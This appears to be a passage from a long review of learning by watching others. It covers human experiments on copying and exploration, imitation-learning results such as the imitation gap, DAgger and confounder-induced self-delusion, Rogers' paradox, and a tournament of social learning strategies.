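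People who copied more chose the risky option more often in the second half of all four tasks. But the average copying weight was only about 8% to 12%, and most people still avoided the risk. Few participants seem to have been very prone to the hot stove effect, since in most of the tasks they gave little weight to their latest result. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers inferred each person's copying weight from the choices it was meant to explain. Copying drew people towards the risky option even in the task where that option was the worse choice.

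### Escaping a false rule about bees

Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) looked at false beliefs more directly in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* Participants saw cartoon bees that varied in four features and chose whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee gave 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one took away 5. Avoiding a bee gave no points and no information.

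Bees were dangerous only if they had two particular features, such as spots and antennae. About half of the participants learned a simpler rule, such as "avoid all bees with spots". Someone who follows this rule never gets stung and so has no reason to doubt it. But they avoid 8 of the 16 kinds of bee, including 4 that are friendly. Over 64 bees, with each kind appearing equally often, they miss 16 of the 48 available points.

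After 64 learning trials and a 32-trial test, some participants began seeing a partner's choice after making their own, but not whether the partner's bee was friendly. A control group continued alone. After another 64 learning trials, a second test showed which participants with a one-feature rule had learned the full rule.

| Experiment | What the participants saw | Escaped with a partner using the full rule | Escaped with a partner using the other one-feature rule | Escaped in the control group |
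|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (176 people) | Another person's choices | 1 of 7 | No significant benefit among 8 | A smaller share of 48 |
| 2 (184 people) | A computer program's choices | A third of 25 | Under 10% of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| 3 (192 people) | A program's choices and a description of its rule | 80% of 25 | Over 30% of 32 | 0 of 19 |

The first experiment relied on whichever pairs happened to form, so it had too few useful pairs to detect even a sizeable benefit. The second and third used programmed partners and showed clear benefits from watching a partner that followed the full rule.

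A partner with the other one-feature rule could also have helped. Suppose Alice avoids bees with spots and Bob avoids bees with antennae. Bob approaches spotted bees without antennae, which are the friendly bees Alice is missing. But he also avoids half of the friendly bees she approaches, so he may look incompetent to her. In the third experiment, over 15% of the people in Alice's position adopted Bob's rule, which is also false, even though their own experience and Bob's choices together pointed to the full rule.

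### Watching how much a partner explores

Ortmann and Luhmann (2023), in *Social Learning from Incomplete Information in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a task in which the better option looks worse at first. Seventy-two students each made 175 choices between two robots that produced oxygen. The reward was

$$R = x + 100h + \text{noise}$$

where x is 900 for one robot and 400 for the other, and h is the number of times the student had chosen the second robot in the last ten trials. The first robot always pays 500 more on the current trial. But each use of the second adds 100 to each of the next ten rewards, so it gains 1,000 later for an immediate loss of 500. Someone who always uses the first robot averages 900, and someone who keeps using the second eventually averages 1,400. A student who moves from the first to the second gets about 400, then 500, then 600, and does better than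 before only on the seventh try.

Every student had a programmed partner, either optimal or random. The optimal partner chose the second robot 95% of the time and so rarely switched. The random partner switched on 75% of trials. Students saw either whether the partner had switched or how much it had earned, but never which robot it had used. Each of the four groups had 18 students.

| What students saw | Partner | Trials on which students switched | Choices of the better robot |
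|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner switched | Optimal | 13% | 16% |
| Whether the partner switched | Random | 27% | 31% |
| The partner's rewards | Optimal | 21% | 44% |
| The partner's rewards | Random | 20% | 26% |

The students who explored least and did worst were those who saw that an optimal partner rarely switched. They seem to have copied its low rate of switching without knowing which robot it was using. Students who saw a random partner's frequent switching explored more, but they didn't come to prefer the better robot. Frequent switching is a poor way to discover a benefit that builds up over repeated choices, since the first robot gives 500 more every time the student compares the two. Ortmann and Luhmann had no group that worked alone, so it is unclear whether watching the optimal partner was worse than having no partner.

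In that experiment, the partner that explored less was also more successful. Danwitz and Von Helversen (2025) separated exploration from success in *Observational Learning of Exploration-Exploitation Strategies in Bandit Tasks*. In two experiments, people worked on several nine-armed bandits, either alone or while seeing the choices of a fictitious agent that tended to explore or to exploit. Both kinds of agent were equally successful. According to Danwitz's conference abstract of almost the same title, the bandits were "restless", meaning the arms' average rewards changed over time.

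People shifted their level of exploration towards the agent's. They also behaved as if they added a bonus to the value of whichever arm the agent chose. If someone values arm 3 at 40 and arm 7 at 45, a bonus of 10 raises arm 3 to 50 when the agent picks it, so the person may try an arm they would otherwise have passed over. Most people seemed to copy regardless of how sure they were, while some copied more when they were uncertain. The task did not give people a false belief to begin with, so the results are evidence that exploration can spread between people, but not that this spread corrects mistakes.

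Being in a group can also reduce exploration. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews studies in which people explored less in groups than alone while the group's results improved. People may also choose unhelpful partners. In an experiment reported in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025), most participants preferred to learn from steady, successful partners rather than exploratory ones. Those who preferred steady partners relied mainly on copying actions. A steady partner is useful if it has settled on the option that the observer wrongly avoids, but a partner that avoids the same option gives the observer no reason to try it.

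### What the observer can infer

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each observer could infer. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the risky option is equally likely to be good, paying 3 or 0 with equal probability, or a dud that always pays 0. It tries the option once and gets 0. The chance that the option is good is now 1/3, so another try has an expected reward of 0.5, and the safe option looks better. The observer then watches someone else who has the same preferences and has also tried each option once.

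| What the other person does next | How the person chooses | Chance that the risky option is good |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the risky option | By the higher average | 100% |
| Takes the safe option | By the higher average | 20% |
| Returns to the risky option | At random | 33% |

An observer can learn from someone's choice whether the risky option is good, or learn nothing, depending on why the person made it. An observer who sees only that the person has stopped switching learns very little, because someone who follows averages will usually settle on one option whether or not the risky one is good. The students who watched the optimal partner's switching were in much the same position.

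In the bee task, participants saw their partner's choices but had to work out the rule behind them. When the researchers described the partner's full rule, the share of participants who escaped rose from a third to 80%, so difficulty inferring the rule had held many of them back. To escape, the remaining 20% still had to realise that they were missing friendly bees and then risk a sting to check. Group members in Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's experiment saw only how many people had chosen each option, so they couldn't tell whether someone had chosen the risky option because it had paid well or just to try it.

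Seeing someone's rewards makes it less important to know why they made a choice, which fits the finding that students who saw the optimal partner's earnings did better. But people don't always make full use of reward information. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compares tasks in which an option became better with tasks in which it became worse. When people saw only the results of their own choices, they later picked the better option 44% of the time if the option had improved and 67% if it had worsened. Seeing the results of both options narrowed this gap from 23 percentage points to 12.

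Observers can also err in the opposite direction. In *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, observers overvalued options that seldom won, compared with people who made the choices, even though both groups saw the same outcomes. The observers' estimates of an option that won 20% of the time did not improve over nine rounds of tests. Watching others might therefore correct an unfounded fear of a good option, but it might also make a bad option look attractive.

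### Small losses and real danger

The worst result of a single choice in the bee task was a loss of 5 points, and the maximum bonus was $4. Losses may sustain false beliefs more than missed gains do, but there is little evidence for this. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) led people to believe that two bags of balls differed, then had them draw from the bags, which had identical contents. In one experiment, 300 people drew to win points, while in the other, 301 people drew to avoid losing points from £5 they thought they had earned.

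After 84 draws, people who faced occasional losses still believed, on average, that the bags differed by 7 percentage points. In the matching group that drew for frequent gains, the average believed difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. These two figures are close. Final payments in both experiments ranged only from £1.50 to £2.50, so the results are a poor guide to how people would respond to a serious threat.

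Real-world losses seem to have lasting effects. *Hot Stove Effect* cites Dittmar and Duchin (2016), who found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes a similar pattern among people who lived through economic crises such as the Great Depression. But these people may have learned something true about risk. Researchers can show that a belief is false in a laboratory experiment because they set the odds, but nobody knows the odds that a manager faces.

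In most of these experiments, participants would have benefited from exploring the avoided option more, and no choice could end their chance of future reward. When a choice can end it, more exploration can do harm. Suppose each try of the option that pays 3 or 0 also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the learner. Over 1,000 steps, always choosing it has an expected total of about 948, compared with 1,000 for the safe option. A learner that gives it up after one bad result is then right to do so, though only by luck. An observer who watches someone else choose the option 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no accident, and may wrongly conclude that the learner was too cautious.

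## When the observer differs from the agent it watches

A hundred safe choices are evidence about the risk to the person who made them, but they are evidence about the observer's own risk only if the same choice would have had the same result for the observer. Every saving from watching or copying depends on this assumption. In the lever example, the two agents had identical machines, so the observer could treat the demonstrator's result as its own.

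### How likely the result must be to carry over

Suppose the demonstrator pulled the untried lever and got a reward of 1. The observer's machine looks the same, but its lever gives the same reward only with probability r and is otherwise a trap.

1. If the observer copies the demonstrator, it earns $T$ with probability r and 0 with probability $1 - r$, so its expected total is $rT$.
2. If it stays with the known lever, it earns $0.5T$.
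3. Copying is therefore better only if r is greater than 0.5.

The horizon cancels out of the comparison, so having more time does not make a doubtful demonstration worth following. With r at 0.6 and 1,000 pulls, copying has an expected total reward of 600, compared with 500 without copying, but 40% of the time the observer earns nothing.

The threshold is this high because every mismatch is fatal. If a mismatch only means the lever pays nothing, the observer loses half a unit by finding out, and copying is worthwhile when r exceeds $1/(T + 1)$. The table covers the cases in between, for 1,000 pulls.

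| Share of mismatches that are traps | Copying is better when r is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.4% |
| 100% | 50% |

Watching more demonstrators of the same kind does not raise r. If 100 identical machines all pay 1, the observer can be very sure about those machines but no surer that its own is like them. It needs evidence about whether its machine resembles the others, and the kind of evidence depends on how the two agents might differ.

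### Different goals

Two diners with different tastes can get different rewards from the same dish. In most experiments on social learning, though, the same choice earns the demonstrator and the participant the same reward. *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024) let their rewards differ. Participants in groups of four played scientists collecting salt from an alien ocean, each interested in a different salt. They made 14 choices per round on a grid and saw where the others searched and what they found.

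Neighbouring squares had similar rewards, and different people's reward maps had a correlation of about 0.6. The richest areas were therefore in roughly the same part of the grid for everyone, but the best square differed from person to person. Someone who copied another person's best choice would usually do well but miss the highest reward on their own map.

The rule that fitted people's choices best treats other people's results as noisier versions of one's own. It estimates the reward in every square from all the results so far, with less influence from distant squares, and assumes that each result has a noise variance of

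$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{own}} + s\,\sigma^2_{\text{social}}$$

where s is 1 for someone else's result and 0 for one's own. In the model's units, a single result with noise σ² moves the estimate for its square by a fraction $1/(1 + \sigma^2)$ of the way towards that result. Witt and colleagues simulated populations that competed and reproduced over 500 generations. This rule took over completely, with the social noise settling at about 3.2, so that one social result moved an estimate about 24% of the way. The 128 people in the first experiment were more sceptical. Among those whom the rule fitted best, the average noise was 12.55, which gives a weight of about 7%, and those who relied more on others earned more.

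When someone else found a high reward, people often searched the squares next to it instead of copying the exact choice. In a second experiment, 132 participants earned more when they could see the others' results than when they worked alone. They also seemed to explore uncertain squares less, using social information in place of some of their own exploration. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.1 but kept the same instructions, a model without social information fitted best. People had apparently learned from experience that the others' results no longer applied to them.

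They could safely learn this by trying because a poor square wasted only one choice. If some squares had been traps, searching beside another person's success could have been fatal. An observer that knows its own goal can instead learn only transitions from the demonstrator and calculate the rewards itself, as in implicit imitation.

### Different abilities

Two agents can have the same goal and still get different results from the same action. A rover with wide wheels may cross soft sand that would trap one with narrow wheels. If a crossing takes 50 steps and the wide-wheeled rover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck at each step, it completes the crossing 99.5% of the time. With a 1 in 100 chance per step, the narrow-wheeled rover completes it only about 61% of the time. Watching a thousand successful crossings by the wide-wheeled rover would give the narrow-wheeled one a very precise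 estimate of the other's odds but almost no information about its own.

The feasibility test in implicit imitation can detect such a difference, but the observer has to try its own actions in the place being tested, which is too late if that place is a trap. It is safer to measure the difference where failure is reversible. The narrow-wheeled rover could drive over a shallow patch of similar sand next to firm ground, record how far its wheels sink, and use this figure to judge the crossing. This assumes the shallow patch is a good guide to the deep one, the same kind of smoothness assumption that the safe-exploration methods needed.

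### Information that the observer cannot see

Differences in what the agents know are harder to notice. Suppose every machine has a label on the back showing whether its new lever is good, a dud or a trap. Experts read the label and pull the new lever only if it is good. In recordings of their pulls, the new lever gives a reward of 1 every time, so an observer that cannot see the labels might conclude that r is 1. On its own machine, the new lever has a 0.1 chance of being good and a 0.3 chance of being a trap, so it is still too dangerous to try.

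The label is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the expert's choice and the result. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that a confounder can also mislead an agent about its own actions. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

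Now the model chooses a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts success with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The error lies in how the agent updates its belief about the hidden fact θ after an action a and a result o. For an expert's action, the correct rule is

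$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

because the expert's choice is itself evidence about θ. For the agent's own action it is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where do(a) marks an action that the agent chose without knowing θ. The middle factor disappears, so the agent learns from the result of its action but not from having chosen it.

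If the agent keeps that factor, it can outweigh direct evidence of failure. In the five-armed bandit that Ortega and colleagues use, the best arm pays 1 on 75% of pulls and each of the others pays 1 on 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the copying agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the failure divides the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But the agent also counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation, which multiplies those odds by six. The odds in favour of arm 3 therefore double with each failed pull.

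| Failed pulls of arm 3 in a row | Belief that arm 3 is best, own pulls counted as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 pulls for each rule. When the agent counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run and spent most of the other two on a wrong arm. When it learned only from results, it ended each run mostly or entirely on the best arm. Three runs prove little, but the calculation shows that the wrong choices were not just bad luck.

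The corrected agent tries several arms before it settles on one, and its behaviour amounts to Thompson sampling. The expert never had to explore, because it knew the best arm. An agent without this knowledge has to try arms to find the best one, and if some arms are traps, each try carries the full risk of hitting one.

Language models can make the same error, because they receive their own earlier output in the same form as anyone else's text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that claims to have cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that there are only tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again because it treats its own first claim as evidence about the menu. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, gives such delusions as one of two structural reasons why predictive models can fail when developers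 turn them into agents. The problem shrinks when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, for instance when the menu is in the conversation.

To remove the error through training, Ortega and colleagues let the agent act while an expert who knows the hidden fact names the action the expert would have taken at each step. Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the agent opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened after opening box 1. Another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a case in which the prize was somewhere else. More recordings do not solve this problem, which they described as open.

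### When the expert never shows the observer's best action

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, describe a case in which copying a perfect expert is worse than doing nothing. An agent faces several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that the agent doesn't know. The others open without a code. In each episode, one of these is newly chosen to give a reward of 2, and the rest give −2.

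The expert knows which door gives a reward of 2 and always opens it. An observer without this knowledge sees the expert open each of the doors that need no code equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random. With four doors, one of which needs a code, the observer gets 2 a third of the time and −2 otherwise, an average of −0.67. Its best policy is to learn the code and open the door that always gives 1, but the expert never opens that door.

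In general, an observer that copies as closely as it can ends up with the average of the expert's policies over all the situations it cannot tell apart:

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

Here S is the full state, and f(S) is the part the observer sees. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

The gap can waste time even if nothing bad happens. In another example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and the expert knows which end. An observer that sees only one square ahead should walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, so an observer that copies it steps left or right at random until it can see an end. If the ends are ten squares away, seeing one takes 81 steps on average instead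 of 9. In a two-dimensional version, observers learned a nearly optimal policy from a teacher that could see exactly as far as they could, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. One remedy is to choose a demonstrator with the observer's limited view, even if it performs less well.

If the expert is fixed, the observer can copy it selectively. The method that Weihs and colleagues propose trains a second policy purely to imitate the expert from what the observer can see. Where this policy predicts the expert well, the observer learns mostly by copying. Elsewhere it learns mostly from reward. The weight on copying is

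$$w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where d measures how far the prediction is from the expert's actual choice and α is a constant. Suppose α is 4. If the second policy gives the expert's action a probability of 99%, w is about 0.96. If it can only guess among three doors, w is about 0.01.

On the doors task, this method reached an average reward of 1, the most an agent without the expert's knowledge can expect. Imitation alone reached −0.59, learning from reward alone reached 0, and existing ways of combining the two reached −0.17. The researchers designed this task to expose the gap, so the size of the advantage doesn't show how much the method would help on ordinary problems. When simulated robots had to reach a given point in a building, the method succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for learning from reward alone. When they had to find a type of object, learning from reward alone succeeded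 slightly more often, 31.6% of the time compared with 29.9%.

### Expert choices as a guide to what is worth trying

An observer that lacks the expert's information can still use the expert's choices to narrow its search. Suppose each machine has ten levers, and the best lever varies by machine. If informed experts have only pulled levers 3 and 7, the observer can ignore the other eight, though it still doesn't know which of the two is best on its own machine.

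*Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm looks for a distribution of hidden situations that would explain the experts' choices, uses it as a starting belief, and then explores by a form of Thompson sampling. The agent's hidden situation has to come from the same distribution as the experts' situations, and the experts have to be reasonably good. In the basic setting, the agent's situation also has to stay the same while it learns. If the better of two arms changed at random in every round, an agent that could not see the change would fall short of always choosing the better arm by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, whatever it did.

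In tests on ten-armed bandits with 1,000 expert choices each, one version of the algorithm had an average regret of 0.7 when the experts nearly always chose the same arm and 24.5 when their choices were widely spread. A learner that knew the true distribution had an average regret of 0.9 and 21.5 in the same two cases, so the remaining regret came mostly from the hidden differences rather than from poor use of the demonstrations.

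Another simulation used a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice that the experts could see and the learner could not. The reward was −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the weak ice. With nine possible locations for the ice and moderately reliable experts, one version of the algorithm averaged 6.0 after 90,000 training steps, the best possible score without seeing the ice. A learner without expert data averaged −23.3. With nearly random experts, the same version of the algorithm did little better, scoring −22.6.

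The learner could fall through this ice during training and continue. On the ten-lever machines, expert choices would leave fewer levers to test but would not make each test safer. Lever 3 may be the best on half the machines and a trap on the other half, and informed experts would pull it only where it is the best.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Even when goals, abilities and information match, an observer may copy imperfectly. For example, a car trained on recordings of a careful driver might steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge of the road. The driver never drifted, so no recording shows how to steer back. The car is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

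Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound. If a copying policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visits, and can lose at most 1 on any step, then its expected loss over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. The table shows the expected number of mistakes when ε is 0.001.

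| Steps | If the policy recovers from each mistake at once | If it never recovers from the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
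2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each state the learner reached.
3. The learner adds these answers to its data and trains again on everything.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designers keep the policy that does best in a final check.

The learner thus gets examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. With enough rounds, its expected loss over $T$ steps is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the learners visited during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within three steps, $u$ is about 3. For 1,000 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the bound is then about 3, compared with 1,000 for the quadratic bound.

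If a wrong action leads into a trap, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also has to let an imperfect learner act to find out where it goes wrong. Ross and colleagues tested it in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where an accident only ends a game. The agents that asked a mentor about unfamiliar states got their answers before acting, which is much safer when a mistake could be irreversible.

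DAgger doesn't solve the problem of hidden information either. Ortega and colleagues point out that it was designed for errors in unfamiliar states, and that an agent that predicts the expert's actions perfectly has little need of it. When the expert knows something the agent cannot see, the bias remains however much data the agent has. Weihs and colleagues tried DAgger and other imitation methods on the doors task, and none of them learned to take the sure reward.

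### Why longer tasks need not be so costly

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed ε, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, so ε can fall as T grows. Suppose the expert follows one fixed rule at every step, and the learner knows that this rule is one of M candidates. The learner watches n complete runs and picks any candidate that matches the expert's actions throughout.

1. Consider a wrong rule that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability greater than p. It survives all n demonstrations with probability less than $(1 - p)^n$.
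2. Adding this up over the list, the chance that any such rule survives is at most $M e^{-pn}$.
3. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to set $p = \ln(M/\delta)/n$.
4. The learner then leaves the expert's path in at most a fraction p of runs. Each of these loses at most T, so the expected loss is at most $pT$.

With a million candidate rules, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.05, p is about 1.7%. The expected loss is at most 1.7 for a task of 100 steps and 17 for one of 1,000, so the bound grows in proportion to T, not T². If the only reward is 1 at the end, as in the lock, the expected loss is at most 0.017 however long the task is.

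The argument fails if the expert uses a different rule at every step. With k candidates for each step, the full list has $k^T$ entries, ln M grows in proportion to T, and the bound is quadratic again. The argument also fails if the true rule isn't on the list, for example because the expert relies on something the learner cannot see. And the bound limits only how often the learner leaves the path, not what happens to it afterwards. At 1.7% per run, the chance of leaving the path at least once in 100 runs could be as high as 82%, which is far too high if a fatal drop lies beside the path.

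### Actions that nobody takes

Demonstrations also do not show why an action is missing from them. The action may be deadly or useless, or nobody may have tried it. It may even be the observer's best choice, like the door with the code. The recordings are the same in each case, so the observer cannot tell these cases apart by watching more of the same demonstrators.

Recordings can also be missing for a reason related to the danger. If one rover in 20 drove onto a dune and sank before it could transmit anything, the surviving recordings contain no attempt to cross the dune. The observer would see the same thing if no rover had tried.

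The reward that demonstrators give up to avoid an action is a clue to how bad they expect it to be. Suppose rovers that know the area go 30 steps out of their way to avoid the dune, losing 0.5 units of reward on each step. They behave as if crossing it would lose them at least 15 units on average. If getting stuck would lose them 500 units, a 3% chance of getting stuck is enough to explain the detour. The observer can conclude that these rovers expect some danger, but not that the dune is usually deadly or that the rovers are right. When demonstrators ignore one of two equally good levers, the observer gets no such clue, because they give up no reward by ignoring it.

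Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know why an action is missing from the demonstrations. Kosoy's mentor takes a best action with at least some minimum probability in every state. If that probability is 10% and the observer has watched 50 choices in one state, the chance that the mentor never took the only best action is about 0.5%. The observer can therefore safely ignore actions it hasn't seen, whether they are deadly or merely useless. This reasoning assumes that what is best for the mentor is also best for the observer, and it can fail badly when that isn't true, as in the example of the expert at the doors. An observer with any doubt about this would do better to ask whether the demonstrator ever tried the action and what happened.

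## When everyone copies and too few explore

An observer that checks whether anyone has tried an action may find that nobody has, because all the others were also waiting to watch. Jung, Kannan and Lutz showed that an observer can keep its regret below a fixed limit, but only because another agent kept exploring. If the other agent had also chosen to watch, the observer would have had nothing to learn from.

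### Two agents, each waiting for the other

Take the lever example without a trap. Two agents have identical machines, and each sees what the other pulls and earns.

1. An agent that tries the lever on the first step expects $0.55T - 0.45$, the same as when it is alone.
2. An agent that waits one step while the other tries earns 0.5 on that step and an average of 0.55 on each later one, or $0.55T - 0.05$.
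3. If both wait forever, each earns $0.5T$.

With 100 pulls, these totals are 54.55, 54.95 and 50. Each agent wants the other to try. If they can make an agreement and expect to meet many new machines, they can take turns and average $0.55T - 0.25$ per machine.

Without an agreement, each agent has to guess what the other will do. Suppose each tries the lever with probability p on every step until one of them has tried it. Compared with trying, waiting leaves an agent 0.4 better off if the other tries on that step and 0.05 worse off if the other waits too. The expected gain and loss are equal when $0.4p = 0.05(1 - p)$, so p is 1/9. If p were higher, each agent would prefer to wait, and if it were lower, each would prefer to try.

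At this balance, about 3.8 steps pass on average before either agent tries. Each agent's expected total is $0.55T - 0.45$, exactly what it would get alone. The delay cancels everything the agents could have gained by watching each other.

Larger groups wait longer. With ten agents, the chance that at least one of the other nine agents tries on a given step has to be 1/9, so each agent tries on only 1.3% of steps. On average, about seven steps pass before anyone tries.

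The possibility of a trap makes waiting far more attractive. With a trap probability of 0.05 and 1,000 pulls, an agent gains about 25 by letting the other go first and loses only 0.025 for each step it waits. At first, each agent therefore tries the lever with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 per step. Half the time, neither has tried it after almost 300 steps, although either would have tried it at once if alone.

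### Rogers' paradox

In the lever example, one try settles the question for good. But when the environment keeps changing, somebody has to keep exploring. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed what copying does to a population in such an environment. A simple version of his argument follows.

In each round, one behaviour is right and earns 1, and all others earn 0. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning reduces their payoff by 0.3, leaving 0.7. Copiers avoid this reduction and do what a randomly chosen member of the population did in the previous round. Between rounds, the environment changes with probability u. If it does, the previously right behaviour becomes permanently wrong.

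Let x be the share of copiers and R the chance that a copier is right. The agent it copies was either an individual learner, which was certainly right, or another copier, which was right with probability R. The behaviour also has to have stayed right since then, so

$$R = (1 - u)\left[(1 - x) + xR\right], \quad \text{which gives} \quad R = \frac{(1 - u)(1 - x)}{1 - (1 - u)x}$$

With u at 0.1, the average rewards are:

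| Share of copiers | Copier | Individual learner | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When copiers are rare, they do very well, because nearly everyone they might copy has just checked the environment. As copying spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and outdated behaviour lasts longer. If agents that earn more become more common, copying spreads until 74% of the population copies. Copiers then earn 0.7, the same as individual learners, and the population earns no more than it did before anyone copied. The population would earn the most with about half its members copying, but an individual learner could then gain 0.12 by becoming a copier.

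*Model 18*, a tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model, explains that the result contradicts the common claim that culture benefits individuals and populations on average, which is why researchers call it Rogers' paradox. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) say that the result is not really paradoxical but seems to conflict with how much humans owe to learning from one another. They simulated a population of 6,400 on a grid, where individuals could copy their neighbours. Random copying raised the population's average in some conditions, but in others it spread even though it pushed the average below what individual learners alone would have achieved.

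### Copying selectively

Rogers' copiers never check whether what they copied still works. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland also studied "critical social learners", who copy first and learn individually only if the copied behaviour fails. Suppose that everyone in the example above does this. In 90% of rounds, copying works and they get the full payoff. In the other 10%, everyone notices the failure and finds the new answer individually, which reduces their payoff by 0.3. The average payoff is 0.97, compared with 0.70 for individual learners. Copying no longer leads to too little exploration, because everyone explores again whenever copying fails.

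In simulations, critical social learning could resolve the paradox, as could the opposite rule of copying only when individual learning has failed. Under some conditions, though, random copying outcompeted both. The simulations assume that an individual can tell that a behaviour is wrong and then switch. If using an outdated behaviour were fatal, a copier whose behaviour had a 10% chance of becoming outdated each round would survive 20 rounds only 12% of the time.

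People adjust how much they copy according to how well copying has worked. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025), 285 people chose repeatedly between two options while seeing what others chose. The majority favoured the better option for some participants and the worse one for the rest. Everyone then faced two new options that were equally good, so following the majority no longer made a difference. On their first new choice, 92% of those who had seen the majority do well followed it, compared with 30% of those who had seen it do badly. A habit of copying can therefore outlast the conditions that made it useful.

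An agent can also copy selectively without seeing other agents' rewards. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses other agents' actions and its own results to estimate whose behaviour is relevant to it. The algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically. But only one agent in the group watches the others, so the result doesn't show what happens when every agent copies this way.

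### A tournament of learning strategies

To find out which mixtures of copying and exploring do well against each other, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held an open computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. They received 104 strategies. Each one controlled simulated agents facing a bandit with 100 arms, most of which paid little. The payoffs changed at random over time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

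- **Innovate** revealed the exact payoff of a random arm that the agent did not know.
- **Observe** gave an error-prone report of an arm that another agent was pulling and what it paid.
- **Exploit** pulled an arm the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Each agent had a 1/50 chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and the offspring that replaced the dead inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed all together.

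The organisers expected a mixture of copying and innovating to win. Instead, the winner, discountmachine, and the runner-up learned almost entirely by observing. Both also trusted old information less. If an agent learned i rounds ago that an arm paid w, they estimated its present payoff as

$$w(1 - p)^i + \bar{w}\left(1 - (1 - p)^i\right)$$

where p is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and $\bar{w}$ is the estimated average payoff of all arms. Suppose that an arm paid 10, the average is 2 and p is 0.05. After one round, the estimate is 9.6. After 20 rounds, it is 4.9, so the agent has more reason to look for something better. Discountmachine used such estimates to decide whether another round of learning was likely to repay the payoff it gave up.

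Copying did well because an agent that exploits normally pulls the best arm it knows, so observers saw arms that had already been selected for high payoffs. If the average payoff is 1, an innovating agent finds an arm that yields 1 on average. Under the tournament's payoff distribution, the better of two random arms yields 1.5 on average, and the best of five yields 2.28. An observer therefore sees much better arms than it would find by innovating, even if the agents it watches are not trying to teach it. When the organisers removed this advantage, copying performed poorly.

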